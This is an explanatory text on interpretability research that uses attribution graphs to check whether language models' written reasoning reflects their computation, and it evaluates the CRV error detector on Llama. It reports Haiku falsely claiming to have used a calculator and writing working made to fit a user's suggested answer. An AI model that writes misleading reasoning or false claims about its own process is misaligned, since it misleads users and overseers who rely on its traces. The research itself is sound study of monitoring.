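The graph shows Haiku adding 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path handles only the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates features for sums ending in 5. Together, the paths give the correct answer, 95, which is the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

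When the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6, the model confidently answered 98, keeping the tens digit but giving the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, although the same logic predicts 92, so Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

The last-digit feature is also active outside arithmetic problems. In one citation, Haiku had to supply the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The feature was active because the volume number ends in 6 and 1959, the year before the journal's founding, ends in 9. Replacing it with the feature for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. A label based only on arithmetic problems would not cover this use.

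When asked how it got 95, Haiku wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the answer in this conversation and found the same parallel paths. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add separately. The explanation correctly justifies 95 but poorly describes how the model found it. The model wrote this explanation after the answer, so it isn't a reasoning trace in the usual sense. If a model writes out the carrying before it answers, it may well use those lines to get the answer.

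### Working made to fit an answer

Lindsey and colleagues also traced calculations that Haiku wrote out before answering. In one, Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it using the square root of 64, as it did in its written working.

Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, so the model was probably guessing. Because graphs are incomplete, the researchers couldn't rule out a calculation they had missed.

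When Haiku was given the problem again, the user claimed to have worked it out by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and Haiku wrote 0.8 for the cosine, which leads to 4. In the graph, features for the user's "4" and for the coming multiplication by 5 activated features for 4 divided by 5, which promoted 0.8. Suppressing any of these groups of features made Haiku less likely to write 0.8.

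When the researchers changed the answer the user suggested, the model's working changed to reach the new answer. In the square-root problem, the working stayed correct whatever the user suggested.

A reader who checks the 0.8 with a calculator might accept it, because the cosine is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians, and 0.8 looks like that value rounded.

A hint test could have established that the user's remark changed the answer. The graph also shows how the remark entered the working, and the result fits Zaman and Srivastava's suggestion that a cue can act through the written steps. The model may really have multiplied 0.8 by 5 to get 4, but the trace misleads the reader about where the 0.8 came from.

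The graph doesn't show why Haiku used the user's answer, since that depends on attention. Lindsey and colleagues also already had a clear idea of what they would find. It would be harder to find made-up working in an ordinary trace without knowing which remark to suspect.

### Looking for errors in many graphs

People can study only a few graphs by hand. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, ICLR 2026) tests whether a program can tell a faulty reasoning step from a correct one by measuring the step's graph. The method is called Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV).

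The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model without special training for long reasoning, with a transcoder trained for each of its 32 layers. The model wrote out solutions to three kinds of problem: logical expressions made of "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not"; arithmetic with single-digit numbers; and grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. The logic and arithmetic problems each had 3, 5, 7 or 10 operations.

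A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled each step as correct or incorrect. For logic and arithmetic, a program provided a second label. After each step, it had the smaller model restate the simplified expression and checked that its value hadn't changed. For example, a step that simplified (3 + 5) × 2 to 8 × 2 passed because both equal 16. The researchers kept a step only if the two labels agreed, and cut each solution off after its first faulty step.

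Four of the researchers also labelled about 700 logic and arithmetic steps by hand. They agreed with one another on 87.3% of the steps and with the larger model on 84.1%. Most disagreements were about steps after the first error, which the cut-off removes.

After this filtering, only 0.2% of the logic steps, 1.2% of the arithmetic steps and 6.6% of the word-problem steps were faulty. Llama's accuracy on the arithmetic problems implies more than 9,000 wrong answers, but the final data contain only about 1,900 faulty steps. The two labels presumably disagreed on most of the missing errors, so CRV's results describe the clearer mistakes. The logic test set, a fifth of the data, has only about 50 faulty steps.

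For each step, CRV builds a graph at the step's last token, prunes it and takes three groups of measurements:

- overall figures, such as the number of active features and how sure the model is of its next token;
- the strength and influence of the features, and how they are spread over the layers;
- the shape of the graph, such as how densely its nodes are linked and how short the routes from prompt to output are.

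A gradient-boosting classifier uses these measurements to estimate the probability that the step is faulty. It adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the mistakes of the earlier ones.

Zhao and colleagues compared CRV with five methods that use only the model's output probabilities and five that use its activations, including two probes. The first three rows give the AUC (0.5 is no better than guessing). The last two give the share of correct steps that a method wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of faulty steps.

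| Measure | Logic | Arithmetic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, best output-based method | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| AUC, best activation-based method | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| AUC, CRV | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| False alarms, best other method | 88% | 63% | 86% |
| False alarms, CRV | 79% | 37% | 80% |

CRV did best on all three, but most of its alarms would be false. Of 10,000 arithmetic steps, about 120 are faulty. At this threshold, CRV would catch 114 of them but also flag about 3,660 correct steps, so only 3 in 100 flagged steps would be faulty.

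The comparison with probes may also overstate CRV's advantage. Both probes scored between 0.53 and 0.56, far below the 0.8 or so that Zhang and colleagues reported for maths. Zhang and colleagues' probes judged whole answers in other models, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But for two of the three sets, Zhao and colleagues' probes worked best on the first layer, which holds little more than the identity of each token, so those probes hardly drew on the model's computation.

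### What the classifier may have learned

The total number of active features largely reflects the length of the text. Each transcoder keeps up to 128 features per token, so with 32 layers the model has up to 4,096 active features for every token so far. Errors are more likely in long problems and late steps, so length is a simpler explanation than faulty reasoning for a higher count at incorrect steps.

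Zhao and colleagues' conference poster compares five measurements of correct and faulty steps in the word problems. The total number of active features separates the two groups best, with an effect size of 0.855. If both groups follow a bell curve, that measurement alone would give an AUC of about 0.73. Classifiers with all the measurements scored between 0.70 and 0.74, so CRV may have learned little beyond length on word problems. A classifier given only the number of tokens would show whether this is true, but none of the methods in the comparison used length.

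The arithmetic results are harder to explain this way. Leaving out the whole group of overall figures, which includes this total, lowered the AUC only from 0.92 to 0.90. Leaving out the strength and influence of the features lowered it most, to 0.88, and leaving out the graph's shape lowered it least, to 0.91. CRV also kept its lead when the researchers looked separately at problems with 5, 7 and 10 operations.

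CRV worked much less well on kinds of problem that it hadn't seen in training:

| Trained on | Tested on logic | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Word problems | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

Two of these scores are below 0.5, so the classifier tended to rate correct steps as more suspicious than faulty ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that different kinds of mistake produce different patterns in the model's computation. Each classifier may instead have learned patterns specific to its dataset, such as where errors usually fall. In either case, a developer would need labelled errors from every kind of task they want to use CRV on. A single classifier trained on all three tasks nearly matched the classifiers trained on one task each for arithmetic and word problems,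 but not for logic.

### Why an unusual graph doesn't prove an error

CRV measures the computation around a step and estimates how often similar graphs came with errors. It doesn't compare the step with its premises. In one of the arithmetic problems, 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), Llama correctly found that 5 + 9 = 14 and then wrote 7 × 14 = 98. The multiplication is right, but the brackets require adding 7 first. A high CRV score is only a reason to check the step against the original expression, and that check proves the mistake.

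Unusual computations can produce valid steps. Haiku's method for 36 + 59 isn't the one taught in schools, but it gives the right answer. A firm misconception may also not show up in the graph, just as a probe may miss it. When Zhao and colleagues plotted their graph measurements in two dimensions, one region contained only correct steps, while all the faulty steps lay in a region that also contained many correct ones. A step's position in that plot could therefore help to show that it was correct, but couldn't prove that it was faulty.

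CRV builds its graph at the last token of a finished step, where the model is computing what to write next, so the graph may reflect the model's reaction to an error as well as the computation that caused it. Graphs built just before the step gave a lower AUC on arithmetic (0.86) and logic (0.69), and the same AUC on word problems (0.70). These earlier graphs can't include a reaction to the error, but they may partly reflect how hard the step is.

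### Correcting a step by changing one feature

A graph can help researchers find a feature to change. In the problem with the brackets, CRV flagged the faulty step, and the researchers found that a feature associated with multiplication was unusually active in the last layer. They returned to the point just before the step, set that feature to zero and let the model continue. It wrote 14 + 7 = 21, then 7 × 21 = 147, which is correct.

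In a second case, the model had to evaluate −(5 + (4 × 9)). It reached 41, then subtracted 41 from −1 and answered −42. The researchers strengthened a multiplication feature, and the model multiplied −1 by 41 to get −41.

Both experiments changed the model's activations and its answer, so they are evidence that these features influence which operation the model writes. They explain less about why it chose the wrong one, because a last-layer feature acts just before the output. Suppressing it may do little more than make the word "Multiply" less likely. The model's misreading of the brackets could have happened several layers earlier.

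Zhao and colleagues say the two cases provide evidence that the signs CRV uses to detect errors also cause them. But CRV measures totals and averages over whole graphs, while each experiment changed a single feature that people had chosen for its meaning. The researchers also knew which operation the model should have chosen. They call the result a proof of concept. Finding out how often such a change helps or harms would take many more cases, including some where the model was right to multiply.

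### Longer traces and larger models

A graph covers one token, and a reasoning trace may have thousands, so one option is to trace only the important tokens. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trained small transcoders to capture what reasoning training had changed in a model, and used them to trace a "Wait" that the model wrote after proposing the answer 70. The largest contributions came from features that promote words of hesitation, and the graph showed no meaningful contribution from the 70 itself. This one case fits the finding by Boppana and colleagues that such remarks don't reliably mark a change of mind. However, the graph treats most of the original model as background, so it could have missed a check there.

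*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens and combines the results into a graph for each sentence. *CodeCircuit* (2026) builds a graph for each line of code that a model writes and uses measurements much like CRV's to judge whether the code is correct. A graph can also start from a probe's score instead of a token, as in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026). For a probe that detects wrong dates, such a graph could show which features led to a date being classified as wrong.

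Other researchers follow influence through a whole trace but leave out the model's internal features. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), the nodes are tokens, and the graph shows how parts of the prompt affect later text through the steps in between. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) does this for models that reason about images. It reports that methods that follow only a few links attribute most of an answer to the model's own recent words and too little to the image those words describe. Its own method adds up every direct and indirect route, so it can trace an answer back to the part of the image it depends on. A graph of this kind could link a conclusion to a remark in the prompt, but it couldn't show an unwritten step such as Texas.

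*ADAG* (2026) automates the description of graphs for larger models. Its main experiments use Llama 3.1 8B and include questions like the one about Dallas. It repeats the analyses on Qwen3 32B, which is four times as large. CRV's results come from one 8-billion-parameter model, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the same signs of error would appear in larger ones.

### Cost, labels and human judgement

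Tracing takes a lot of computing. Zhao and colleagues trained their transcoders on 10 billion tokens of text with 32 high-end graphics processors. They estimate that CRV needs orders of magnitude more computing than methods based on outputs or activations, and don't propose it for routine use. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), one graph for a simple question about an image took 20 minutes on a single processor. The Nemotron traces described earlier average 154 steps, so making one graph per step at that rate would take more than two days. Software such as *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training transcoders and building graphs, may reduce the computing needed. For now it makes more sense to pick out a few steps with a method that needs less computing, and trace only those.

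Larger transcoders reduce the error nodes but don't remove them. The largest one for Haiku still had a reconstruction error of about 22%. Larger transcoders also tend to have narrower features. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku twelve prompts that it completed with the word "during" and found no single feature that was active on all of them. Experiments can still confirm a particular link, as with Texas and California, but these two problems mean that the model may have used something the graph doesn't show.

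People can also misread the features. Even with addition, where the researchers could test every feature on all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100, they at first mistook the feature for adding 6 and 9 for one that represents sums ending in 5. Features for tone, doubt or refusal can't be tested as completely. To guard against wishful labelling, Lindsey and colleagues fix their labels and groups before they measure the effect of any change. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses clustering to reduce the work of labelling groups, and *ADAG* has Claude Opus 4.6 summarize them. These methods save time, but a language model can also give a feature a plausible wrong name, so the experiments are still necessary.

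CRV needs labelled errors, which are easiest to get in arithmetic and logic, where a program can generate problems and check each step. For research mathematics, experts or a proof assistant such as Lean would have to provide the labels. If Lean can label a step, it can also check it directly, so in that case a graph would be useful mainly to a developer who wants to know why the model went wrong.
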